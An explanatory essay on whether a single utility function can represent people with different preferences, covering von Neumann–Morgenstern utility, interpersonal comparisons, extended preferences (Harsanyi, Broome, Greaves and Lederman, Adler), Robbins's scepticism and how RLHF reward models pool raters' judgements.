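# Can one utility function represent people who value different things?

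## What is a utility function, and what could it mean to share one?

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose, and philosophers use them to state what rational choice requires. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which covers both uses, the individual "prefers (or should prefer)" the consequence with the higher value. AI developers use something very similar, a learned score that steers a language model towards the responses people like.

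A utility function ordinarily represents one person's preferences, but economists, governments and AI developers often want a single function that represents many people who value different things. Whether they can have one depends on what they want it to do. Explaining why requires a few ideas from decision theory, the study of how a person's beliefs, preferences and choices should fit together.

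### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose Ana is choosing a holiday, and she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, 2015). Any numbers that rise in the same order represent her ranking, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 1,000. For a finite list of options, such numbers exist exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that Ana can compare any two options (a tie counts). Transitive means that if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, then she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.

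Philosophers dispute whether rational preferences must be complete and transitive. Someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and it is not obvious that rationality requires them to form one. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little to trade from A to C, then to B, then back to A, ending with the option she started with and less money.

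The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 1,000 represent Ana's ranking equally well, so the gaps between them mean nothing. Ana might think Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam, and her ranking would be the same. Averages of such numbers are meaningless for the same reason. Suppose one prospect has an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first prospect looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second prospect now looks better.

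Choices between gambles can show how far apart the ranked options are in utility. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this method in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in the 1940s. Suppose Ana can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery ticket that sends her to Cardiff if it wins and Amsterdam if it loses. She takes the ticket if Cardiff is nearly certain and Bangkok if Cardiff is very unlikely. At some chance in between, she is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, and we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) equals the average utility of the ticket, which is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. If she were instead indifferent when the chance of Cardiff was one in ten, u(Bangkok) would be only 0.1.

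This procedure takes for granted that Ana values a gamble by its average, or expected, utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when that is legitimate. Her preferences among gambles must be complete and transitive, and they must meet two further conditions:

- Continuity: if Ana ranks three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. No outcome is so terrible that no odds could make up for it.
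- Independence: if Ana prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after both have been diluted with the same chance of the same third thing.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, whose expected value ranks every gamble just as she does. She doesn't need to calculate anything or know that the function exists. People break the conditions in experiments, especially independence, so the function is an idealisation even of one person's preferences.

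With such a function, we can interpret differences in utility through a person's choices. The economist Harsanyi (2008) gives a general test in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. By this test, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is bigger for Ana than the step from Bangkok to Cardiff if she would rather have Bangkok for certain than an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both objected that numbers obtained this way reflect only a person's attitude to gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi disagreed. The objection has some force, because Ana's 0.75 might come from a fondness for Bangkok or from a dislike of risk, and we can't tell which from her choices among gambles.

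### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

Ana's scale ran from 0 to 1 only because those numbers are convenient. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, the new numbers represent her preferences equally well.

| Option | u | 10u + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 5 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 12.5 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 15 |
| Even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff | 0.5 | 10 |

Both columns put the four options in the same order. The ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff still matches Bangkok, since 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 15 = 12.5. In either column, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. No choice Ana could make would favour one set of numbers over the other, and the same holds for any function au + b with a > 0. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and degree sizes, but if one rise in temperature is three times another on one scale, it is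 also three times as large on the other.

This freedom does no harm with one person, but it becomes a problem with two. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical preferences, including over gambles, and must divide one trip to Cardiff and one to Bangkok between them. If we use u for both, their total utility is 1.75 whoever gets Cardiff. If we use 10u + 5 for Ben, the total is 15.75 when he gets Cardiff and 13.5 when Ana does, so Cardiff should apparently go to him. If we rescale Ana's numbers instead, it should apparently go to her, even though nothing about either person has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the underlying point with two travellers who have identical preferences, though one may find Cardiff a dream come true while the other finds it the best of a bad lot.

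### Comparing one person with another

To settle who should get Cardiff, someone has to compare Ana with Ben, and there are two quite different comparisons to make.

A level comparison is a judgement that one person in some outcome is at least as well off as another person in the same or a different outcome. For example, you make one if you think that a friend who has just lost her job is worse off than a friend with a cold. In symbols, a level comparison has the form u_i(x) ≥ u_j(y), where u_i(x) is the utility of outcome x for person i.

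A unit comparison is a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's gain or loss. In Harsanyi's everyday example, he has a ticket to a Mozart concert that he cannot attend, and he wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. He needs to know whose evening the ticket would improve most, but not which friend is happier overall. He thinks most comparisons people make in daily life are of this sort.

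Each comparison requires people's utility scales to have something in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes what they must share in terms of how far everyone's numbers can be changed without losing real information. If each person's function may be stretched and shifted separately, as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may, neither unit comparisons nor level comparisons are meaningful. If everyone's function must be stretched by the same factor but may be shifted separately, only unit comparisons are meaningful. If the stretch and the shift must both be the same for everyone, both comparisons are meaningful.

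The rule for judging outcomes determines whether we need to compare people's units of utility or their levels. A utilitarian ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utilities, so only the units need to be comparable. Adding 5 to all of Ben's numbers raises every total by 5 and doesn't change the ranking, but multiplying them by 10 can change it, as it did when it broke the tie over the trip to Cardiff in Ben's favour. A rule that favours whoever is worst off, such as a version of Rawls's theory stated in terms of utility, requires comparable levels, because we have to identify that person to apply it.

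Harsanyi shows, however, that anyone who accepts von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and level comparisons has in effect accepted unit comparisons too. Suppose Ana in one situation is exactly as well off as Ben in another, and the same is true of a second, better pair of situations. Then Ana's gain in moving from her worse situation to her better one equals Ben's, which fixes a common unit. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can make such comparisons on good grounds, but the mathematics shows that they cannot be derived from two people's choices among gambles alone.

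### Three things "the same function" could mean

Ben, unlike Ana, puts Amsterdam first and Cardiff last. There are at least three ways one might still claim that a single utility function represents them both.

One way to give Ana and Ben a shared utility function is to claim that they have the same underlying preferences. Perhaps Ben likes Amsterdam because his sister lives there. If she moved to Cardiff, he would go to Cardiff, and if Ana had a sister in Amsterdam, she would go to Amsterdam. They agree once each trip is described by everything it would bring the traveller. The general claim is that all differences in taste disappear when outcomes are described fully enough. Harsanyi remarks that comparing people would then pose no problem, since each could work out another's utility by imagining themselves in the same position. He does not believe the claim, because people differ in how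 much satisfaction they can get from the same resources.

Harsanyi proposes a single formula, V(A_i, R_i), that takes the person as an input. A_i is the position of person i, or the resources available to them, and R_i lists the psychological characteristics that explain their tastes, which come from genes, education and experience. V is the same for everybody, although Ana and Ben get different values from it in the same city. It represents the psychological laws that lead from a person's characteristics to their utilities, and it puts everyone on one scale. Anybody could write a formula that just lists Ana's utilities under her name and Ben's under his, but the zero and the unit of each entry would still be arbitrary. Harsanyi concedes that nobody knows V's true form. People have to rely on their own estimates of it, and he expects these to go wrong most often across differences of culture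 and background.

The remaining possibility is to combine the utility functions of people who differ into one function for the group. This doesn't require Ana and Ben to have any hidden agreement, or us to have a theory of their psychology. We could score the cities for each person from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then add the scores. Economists call this kind of scaling a normalisation. It is a decision about how to count people, and their choices can't settle it. If Ben, like Ana, rates Bangkok at 0.75, the sums are 1 for Amsterdam, 1.5 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. The combined function ranks Bangkok first, although neither of them would have picked it. That ranking may be sensible if they have to travel together, but it doesn't describe what either of them wants.

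### How AI models learn from people's comparisons

AI developers routinely build a combined function of this sort when they train language models. The technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then ask people, here called raters, which of two responses to the same prompt is better, because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They use many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a single score and tends to score the responses raters preferred higher. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its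 earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model.

Liu and colleagues treat the score as a utility that nobody observes directly. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so preference data cannot be used to fix the zero, which is as arbitrary as Ana's.

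Ana's utilities came from one person's choices, but a reward model usually learns from the choices of many. In one comparison that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, and the rater prefers the answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa to the one that names Jacob Zuma. Pooling helps with such questions because other raters can outvote those who get the answer wrong. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a different kind of example, a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Raters can disagree about the poems without anyone being mistaken, but a single score still has to fall somewhere between their judgments. Lambert observes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies a utility function for an individual agent, and that the usual picture of reward fits badly once developers reduce many people's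 desires to one function.

Human comparisons are now one part of this stage of training, which Lambert says also includes training on problems whose answers a program can check and judgements from other AI models. They are still in use, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. The training as a whole also aims at values that Anthropic has set down in a written constitution.

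If a model trained in this way has to advise one person, we must also decide whose utility function it should use. Suppose Ana is travelling alone and asks an AI adviser where to go. Her own function ranks Cardiff highest. The function that combines hers with Ben's ranks Bangkok highest, but on Ana's own function Bangkok scores lower than Cardiff by a quarter of the distance between her worst option and her best. A function built to suit any reasonable traveller might rank another destination highest. Even a perfect method of combining preferences would not show that the adviser should use the combined function for a choice that affects only Ana. The difficulty would mostly disappear if Ana, Ben and the reasonable traveller fundamentally wanted the same things.

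## Do people with different tastes have the same preferences underneath?

Some economists have argued that people with different tastes have the same underlying preferences. If so, nobody would need to combine Ana's utility function with Ben's.

### Same tastes, different skills

The best-known version of this idea comes from Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). The Latin title means "there is no disputing about tastes." Stigler and Becker proposed that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason that nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, which is that both stay the same from year to year and are the same for everyone. People usually read the phrase differently, to mean that argument has to stop once two people find they like different things.

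Stigler and Becker argue that people don't value most of the goods they buy for their own sake. A household combines those goods with its time, knowledge and skill to produce what it wants, such as the appreciation of music, euphoria or social distinction. In their model, everyone has the same utility function over these products, but some people face a higher cost of producing them. They call the full cost of producing one more unit, including the person's time, the product's shadow price.

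Stigler and Becker think that as people hear more good music, their taste for it stays the same and the price of appreciating it falls. Economists had long accepted that the taste itself was likely to grow stronger. Suppose an hour of listening gives a novice one unit of music appreciation and a practised listener two, and each could have earned £20 in that hour. A unit then costs the novice £20 and the practised listener £10. The practised listener consumes more appreciation, as people generally do when something gets cheaper, possibly in fewer hours of listening. Listening also builds skill, so part of a young listener's hour is an investment in cheaper appreciation later.

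Unlike listening to music, each dose of heroin reduces the user's capacity to produce the euphoria he wants, so euphoria becomes more expensive over time. If his demand for euphoria responds only weakly to its price, his heroin use grows even as the euphoria shrinks. This analysis yields the testable prediction that a tax would have little effect on addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good like heroin, but a large effect on the use of a good that is addictive in the way music is.

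Stigler and Becker offer shared tastes as a method. They write that their thesis does not permit direct proof, and that economists should choose between the two views of taste by asking which explains more. Assuming shared tastes makes an economist look for hidden differences in price and income instead of stopping at "tastes differ". In their conclusion they call the hypothesis both "trivial" and "a demanding challenge". They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which is the kind of difference a theory of shared tastes should explain.

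The method can also hide a difference in taste by renaming it. Stigler and Becker point out that their analysis of music can be restated as saying that an hour of music adds more to the utility of someone with more musical skill. Many people would call that a stronger taste for music. If "skill" can mean whatever makes one person enjoy something more than another person does, no observed choice could show that their tastes differ.

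Even if the hypothesis is true, Ana and Ben share a utility function only over the final products. If both want company and Ben's sister lives in Amsterdam, a weekend there gives Ben more company than it gives Ana, and their rankings of the cities still differ. Anyone advising Ana would have to know what each city can give her.

### Putting the causes of taste into the outcome

Harsanyi and the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Kenneth Arrow make a more ambitious argument about extended preferences, which are preferences between whole situations that include who you are. You have an extended preference if you would rather be Ana, with her tastes and circumstances, than Ben with his.

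We can't tell from Ana's and Ben's ordinary preferences which of them is better off, but one person's extended preferences rank Ana's situation against Ben's. If everybody had the same extended preferences, we could treat the shared ranking as the truth about who is better off, and we would have derived it from preferences alone.

The argument that everybody has the same extended preferences starts from Harsanyi's universal formula, which takes the causes of a person's tastes as an input and gives that person's utilities. Anyone shaped by exactly the same causes as Ana would prefer Cardiff too. The last step is to move the causes into the description of the outcome. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome 1993) quotes Kolm on whatever makes two people's preferences differ: "Let us place this 'something' within the object of the preferences". Kolm concludes that their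 preferences are then necessarily identical. Arrow similarly proposes to count the ability to enjoy wine, as well as the wine itself, among the goods a person receives.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate Harsanyi's version with two lives. One person would choose a life of adventure together with a taste for adventure, while another would choose a quiet life together with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi thinks these descriptions are incomplete, and that the two people will agree once each description also includes the history that produces the taste.

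### Broome's reply

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the universal formula exists but denies that it represents a preference everyone shares. He shows why with an example about one person getting older.

Suppose your preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on your age, t, and this function represents them:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

At 25 you give excitement three times the weight of comfort, and at 75 the weights are reversed. Broome puts a semicolon before the t, which stands for age, because age is a cause of your preference, while comfort and excitement are its objects, the things you are choosing between.

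When c is greater than e, U rises with t, and it is tempting to conclude that a person with more comfort than excitement likes getting older. But we can divide the whole function by t/100 and get another one:

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

At any given age, this only multiplies every utility by the same positive number, so V ranks combinations of comfort and excitement exactly as U does. But if e is greater than 1, V falls as t rises. For example, a comfortable life might have c = 4 and e = 2, and an exciting one c = 2 and e = 4, with logarithms to base 2.

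| Age | U, comfortable life | U, exciting life | V, comfortable life | V, exciting life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 5 | 7 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 75 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

U and V rank the two lives the same way in each row. You prefer the exciting life at 25, are indifferent at 50 and prefer the comfortable life at 75. But in the columns for the comfortable life, U rises with age and V falls. Since both functions represent your preferences and their causes equally well, neither change can show whether you would like to be older. You may have a view about that, but these functions don't represent it.

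So the formula gives a separate ranking of comfort and excitement for each age t, although it looks like a single ranking of combinations of comfort, excitement and age. Likewise, a formula that includes all the causes of anyone's preferences gives a separate ranking for each set of causes. We can rescale the utilities for each set separately, just as we could rescale Ben's utilities without changing Ana's. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities would not help, because we can also multiply them by a different positive number at each age.

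A defender might answer that people often do have preferences about the causes of their preferences. For instance, they care about their education, which shapes what they want. Broome agrees, but says that such a thing still has two separate roles, as a cause of preferences and as an object of them. Suppose comfort is addictive, so that the weight you give to it depends on how much you now have. If you have 60 units of comfort, you prefer 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. If you have 40 units of comfort, your preference is reversed. The function must therefore include both the comfort you have and the comfort you are considering.

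Merging the two gives a function that seems to show which combination leaves you better off overall, but the result depends on which version we merged. Replacing t with c in U makes the two combinations exactly equal, while doing the same in V makes 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement clearly better. Broome holds that there is no reason to treat either function as the right one, and that the argument for universal extended preferences relies on the same merger on a larger scale.

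The universal formula would still be useful if we knew it. We could enter Ana's history and learn how she ranks the cities. Some developers build reward models that take information about the person as an input for much the same reason. But if the formula gave a larger number for Ana's history than for Ben's, we could not conclude that Ana is better off.

### Disagreement about whole lives

Broome also thinks that people's extended preferences plainly differ. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics and conditions in the Britain of the time, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows that he would not value knowledge as he does now if he were a financial adviser, but he compares the two lives using the values he has now. Kolm seems to think that considering a cause of your preferences as one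 more feature of an outcome frees you from its influence, which Broome calls "a fantasy".

Harsanyi mixes the causal argument for shared extended preferences with another one, which Broome finds harder to dismiss. If you took on every characteristic of the financial adviser, nothing of your own personality would remain. Her life would therefore be exactly as good for you as it is for her, and equally good for anyone else who took on her characteristics. If people prefer what would be better for them, they should all rank such lives the same way.

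Broome accepts everything in the argument except the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. He considers two defences of it. The first is that a life is better for you because you prefer it. That would mean the financial adviser's life goes better than the academic's because you prefer it, which is absurd. The second is that there is an independent fact about which life is better, and people's preferences track it when they are rational and well informed. The argument then shows at most that rational and well-informed people agree, a limit that both Harsanyi and Arrow acknowledged.

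Broome doubts that even rational, well-informed people would have the same preferences. He values adding to knowledge and the financial adviser values an opulent life, and he sees no reason to call either of them irrational or misinformed. Life contains different sorts of goods, and he doesn't believe there is an objective scale for weighing every quantity of one against every quantity of another. He suspects that people who expect agreement are assuming that a good life consists of a single thing, such as happiness, which each life contains in some definite amount. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about this assumption. Someone who believes that only happiness matters has a reason to expect agreement among the well informed, but that reason comes from a theory of what is good for people, not from the causes of their preferences.

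Greaves and Lederman note that Harsanyi sometimes wrote as if utility meant felt satisfaction. On that reading, the single formula he proposed for everybody could be a law relating a person's circumstances and psychology to how much satisfaction they feel, and Broome's rescaling would not affect it. It would still not follow that everyone prefers lives with more satisfaction.

### Can you prefer to be someone else?

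One might object that extended preferences make no sense. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena is supposed to prefer being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. But Makena knows she could not have been Laurence.

Greaves and Lederman answer with a case from the philosopher John Perry. Perry is in a supermarket and knows that someone is spilling sugar. He straightens the sack in his own trolley when he realises that he is the one spilling it. His new belief is about which person in the shop he is, and a complete description of the shop, with everybody named, could leave that out. Philosophers commonly represent the missing information with a centred world, which is a possible world paired with a person in it.

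Preferences can compare pairs, each made up of a world and a person. Makena's extended preference ranks one pair, a world and Makena, above another, a world and Laurence. She doesn't have to imagine the impossible situation in which Makena is identical to Laurence. She also doesn't have to forget who she is, because people can prefer things they know to be false, as a sick person prefers to be well. Her ordinary preference for meat over fish is the special case in which she is the person in both pairs. This seems a good answer to the objection that extended preferences are nonsense, so the case against a shared utility function can't rest on that objection.

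Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that people with different tastes don't share the same underlying preferences. In their version of his example, Olga values understanding and Neil values high earnings. Each prefers their own kind of life, even when the description of each life includes the values that go with it and everything that caused those values. More information and more consistent thinking would not remove this difference. Greater rationality would do so only if being "rational" included having the right values.

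### What happens if extended preferences differ

If extended preferences differ, anyone who wants to use them to compare people has to combine them into one ranking of lives. Greaves and Lederman consider how to do this under the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being, on which an outcome is better for Ana exactly when Ana, suitably informed and rational, prefers it for herself. The combined ranking should therefore respect each person's preferences about their own life, and it should also respect any comparison on which everyone agrees. These modest requirements can conflict. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, x and y, and Ana and Ben rank the four possible situations as follows.

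| Rank | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | being Ben in y | being Ana in y |
| 2 | being Ana in x | being Ben in x |
| 3 | being Ana in y | being Ben in y |
| 4 | being Ben in x | being Ana in x |

Ana prefers x for herself, so Ana in x is better off than Ana in y. Ana and Ben both rank Ana in y above Ben in x. Ben also prefers x for himself, so Ben in x is better off than Ben in y. But both rank Ben in y above Ana in x. The combined ranking is therefore circular, even though each person's own ranking is consistent.

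The problem is that Ana thinks y would be the better outcome if she were Ben, while Ben thinks x is better for himself. Harsanyi's theory addresses this with the principle of acceptance, which requires everyone to accept each person's preferences about that person's own life. Greaves and Lederman argue that the theory can be developed in three ways, all of them bad.

The principle of acceptance is false if "rational and informed" has its usual modest meaning. Olga may think so little of a banker's tastes that, if she had to have them, she would want them frustrated. She would rather work as an academic with a banker's preferences than as a banker with the same preferences. A theory that counts preferences like hers will sometimes contradict people's preferences about their own lives, which it was meant to respect.

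The theory might instead require that rational and informed people never rank two lives in a way that contradicts the facts about which is better. Olga must then defer to Neil about Neil's life, and the principle of acceptance holds. But whenever two such people rank two lives in opposite ways, neither life can be better and the two can't be equally good, because any of these verdicts would contradict someone's ranking. Greaves and Lederman think that in a medium-sized country, at least two people will disagree about almost any pair of different people's lives. If one person thinks education makes a life worse, a life with more education is no longer better than an otherwise similar life with less.

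The theory could instead require idealised preferences to match the facts about well-being completely. Everyone's idealised preferences would then agree, but only by definition. What Robert would want if he were fully rational could depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he doesn't care about her, because his idealised preferences must match hers. The idealisation may also replace values that a person holds deeply. And the account is circular, because it defines rational preferences as those that fit what is better, and what is better as what rational preferences favour.

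Greaves and Lederman conclude that defenders of the preference-satisfaction theory should look for another basis for comparing people's well-being. The argument seems strong against anyone who wants to base those comparisons on preferences alone. Broome has no doubt that we can make such comparisons, and he concludes that they rest on something other than preferences.

### Adler's reconstruction

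The legal scholar Matthew Adler keeps extended preferences but gives up the claim that everyone shares them. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014) begins with his criticism of Harsanyi, who asks us to imagine being other people. Adler objects that a woman born in 1980 could not have been Cleopatra, a difficulty that Greaves and Lederman later answered with centred worlds. He adds that a person may prefer one position to another for reasons unconnected with well-being. A strictly impartial person might not mind whether she is the person with $20,000 or the person with $100,000 in the same society, although the richer position is normally the better one to be in.

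Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare two outcomes for Cleopatra, you ask which you would want for her if you cared only about her. You can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so to compare her life with his, you judge directly which of them is better off. People will disagree, and Adler combines their views with his Pooling Rule, which says that one life is at least as good as another if and only if everybody ranks it at least as high.

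Greaves and Lederman object that a judgement about who is better off is a belief, and that Adler has given up on deriving well-being from preferences. Adler grants that his account explains well-being partly through people's thoughts about well-being, but he denies that this is a vicious circle, just as it is informative to say that an object is red if it looks red to normal observers, even though this mentions redness. His reply may well save his account of well-being, but it doesn't rescue the idea that well-being can be derived from preferences alone.

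The Pooling Rule also gives every person a veto, which is the main objection to it in *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016). If rational people's views are at all diverse, almost no two lives will be comparable, although it seems obvious that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. Greaves and Lederman also prove that any rule meeting a few weak conditions, such as treating everyone equally and respecting unanimous preferences, gives everyone a veto over a wide range of comparisons. To avoid this, they suggest dropping the condition that the ranking of two lives must depend only on how people rank those two.

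Adler replies that if facts about well-being are whatever suitably informed and rational people would agree on, then there is no fact where they disagree. When people's views conflict, his rule produces a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The set includes functions for every person's extended preferences, and one life counts as at least as good as another only when every function in the set gives it at least as high a utility. How damaging the resulting vetoes are depends on how often suitably informed and rational people would disagree, and nobody has observed such people. Adler leaves the search for better rules to future work.

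## Can one person's gain be measured against another's?

Ana and Ben don't share a utility function, so weighing her gains against his requires a common unit. Their choices among gambles don't provide one, and neither do extended preferences if those differ from person to person. Many economists have concluded that no common unit exists.

### What the sceptics denied

Jevons (1871), in *The Theory of Political Economy*, thought economists could measure one person's feelings indirectly, as physicists measure gravity by the swing of a pendulum. He thought that what people buy and how long they work show when two pleasures are equal for them. But he saw no way to compare the strength of feelings between two people. One mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, and if the ratio were the same for every kind of feeling, nobody would ever discover it. Similarly, multiplying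 all of Ben's utilities by 1,000 changes none of his choices. Jevons didn't think economics needed the comparison, because each person weighs a motive only against other motives in their own mind.

The economist Lionel Robbins objected that his colleagues were comparing one person's gain with another's without admitting it. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he examined a popular argument for redistribution. According to this argument, the more of something a person has, the less he values a little more of it, so a rich man values an extra pound less than a poor man does. On this reasoning, moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, provided production doesn't suffer. Robbins accepted that a person values extra units less as he gets more of them, but he denied that anything follows about how a rich man's valuation compares with a poor man's.

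To show the difference, Robbins imagined two disagreements. If you think a man prefers n to m and I think the reverse, we can ask him, or offer him both and see which he chooses. But suppose we disagree about how much satisfaction A gets from £1,000 a year and B from £2,000. Asking them wouldn't settle it, because each might insist that he gets more from his last pound, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Robbins noted that Western democracies treat people in similar circumstances as equally capable of satisfaction, and he was happy to accept this as a convenient assumption. But if a visitor from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste, "we could not refute him".

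Economists have drawn at least three conclusions from passages like these, each of which needs a different argument: that comparisons between people are meaningless, that nobody can know whether they are true, and that they are value judgements.

If a utility function only summarises one person's choices, as on the textbook view described in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016), comparisons between people are meaningless, because the choices don't fix a unit and the function represents nothing else. But Jevons and Robbins were discussing satisfaction. Jevons's example of a thousandfold difference between two minds presupposes that the comparison means something, since the difference would be real even if nobody could detect it. Concluding that the comparison is meaningless because nobody can test it requires the further assumption that untestable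 statements have no meaning. The logical positivists held roughly that view, and Harsanyi thinks their influence led economists and philosophers to exaggerate the difficulty of comparing people's satisfaction.

Robbins called comparisons "essentially normative". Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, points out that Robbins distinguished them from judgements about which ends a policy ought to serve, which he also considered unscientific. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that only the judgements about ends are value judgements. Suppose a policy helps Ana more than it hurts Ben. To conclude that we should adopt it, we also need a principle, such as that we should maximise total welfare. Somebody who wanted to minimise total welfare could accept the same comparison and oppose the policy because of it. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*,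 therefore calls comparisons "subjective judgements of fact".

Ng seems to be right about happiness, but values can still influence what we choose to compare. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) mentions a contented slave and a self-pitying millionaire with expensive tastes. Many people would say that the millionaire has the better life, even if they agreed that the slave feels happier.

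The remaining claim, that nobody can know how two people's satisfactions compare, is the most serious of the three. Robbins himself thought it made little practical difference. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, he described the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender". An article in Mises Wire, an economics magazine, notes that he did not dismiss such comparisons as meaningless in that comment.

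### Inferring other people's feelings

Harsanyi starts by asking you to imagine yourself in Ben's position, with his tastes and background. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, explains that Harsanyi relies here on a "similarity postulate", the assumption that once you have fully taken on Ben's outlook, your preferences and his are the same. Harsanyi defended the postulate as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis available.

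This gives us a reply to Robbins's visitor, who believes in a tenfold difference between castes that doesn't affect how anybody behaves. We can't disprove it, but we also can't disprove that one caste sees colours ten times more vividly, and we don't normally take a hypothesis seriously just because its author has made it untestable. Robbins could reply that preferring simplicity is just another convention, but if so, it is one that scientists use all the time.

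The postulate helps less when people visibly differ. If Ana is exuberant and Ben reserved, assuming that they are alike underneath doesn't tell us how much of the difference is in their feelings rather than their manner. Harsanyi gives the example of people who claim to get great enjoyment from a very esoteric kind of abstract art that leaves him cold despite his best efforts. He may have no way to decide whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases, and that we judge ordinary pleasures and calamities much better. We will make mistakes in these comparisons, but they must be meaningful for us to get them wrong.

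Gandjour thinks an objection that the philosopher Ruth Weintraub raised against Donald Davidson also defeats the "conversion ratios" with which Harsanyi turned everybody's utilities into a common unit. Davidson, also a philosopher, held that we can't make sense of other people's behaviour without projecting some of our own beliefs and desires onto them, so interpreting people already involves comparing them with ourselves. Weintraub replied that this only forces us to put everyone on the same scale, and doesn't show that a given distance on the scale represents an equally strong preference in each person.

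I would put the point less strongly. The observer gets the common unit from the similarity postulate rather than discovering it, so the comparison can be no more certain than the postulate.

Ng adds that a quantity can be real even when it is hard to judge. If two containers of different shapes hold similar amounts of water, you may not be able to tell which holds more, but that doesn't make volume unmeasurable. He also finds it incredible to deny that preferences have intensity. You prefer your present situation to the same situation plus an ant bite, and you prefer the ant bite to a pool of sulphuric acid, but the second preference is obviously much stronger. To extend the point from one person to two, Ng argues that feelings depend on brains, which are physical and evolved, so comparing different people's feelings should be possible in principle. He concedes that this is far harder in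 practice than finding out what somebody prefers.

Pivato points out that people also routinely compare their own selves at different times. A woman may say that she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager, although her tastes and personality have changed a great deal. Someone deciding whether to go to university or have psychotherapy is choosing between future selves who will want different things. Pivato treats these as comparisons between different minds. But a sceptic can accept the woman's judgement because she remembers being a teenager, and still doubt our judgement about Ben because we have no memory of being him.

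### What it costs to refuse

According to Scarantino, economists began to follow Robbins in 1939, when Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks launched a "New Welfare Economics" that made no comparisons between people. Without such comparisons, an economist can still say that one outcome is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. This rule, called the Pareto principle, cannot rank two outcomes when moving from one to the other makes one person gain and another lose.

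In an example from Argenziano and Gilboa, Frank and Ted are economics professors who both drive to work, and there is one reserved parking space beside their building. Frank uses a wheelchair and Ted walks easily. Almost everyone, including Ted, would say that Frank should have the space, but the Pareto principle doesn't rank the two options because Ted loses if Frank gets it. Robbins accepted consequences of this kind. He wrote that economic theory alone could not show that a graduated income tax does less harm than taxing everybody the same amount.

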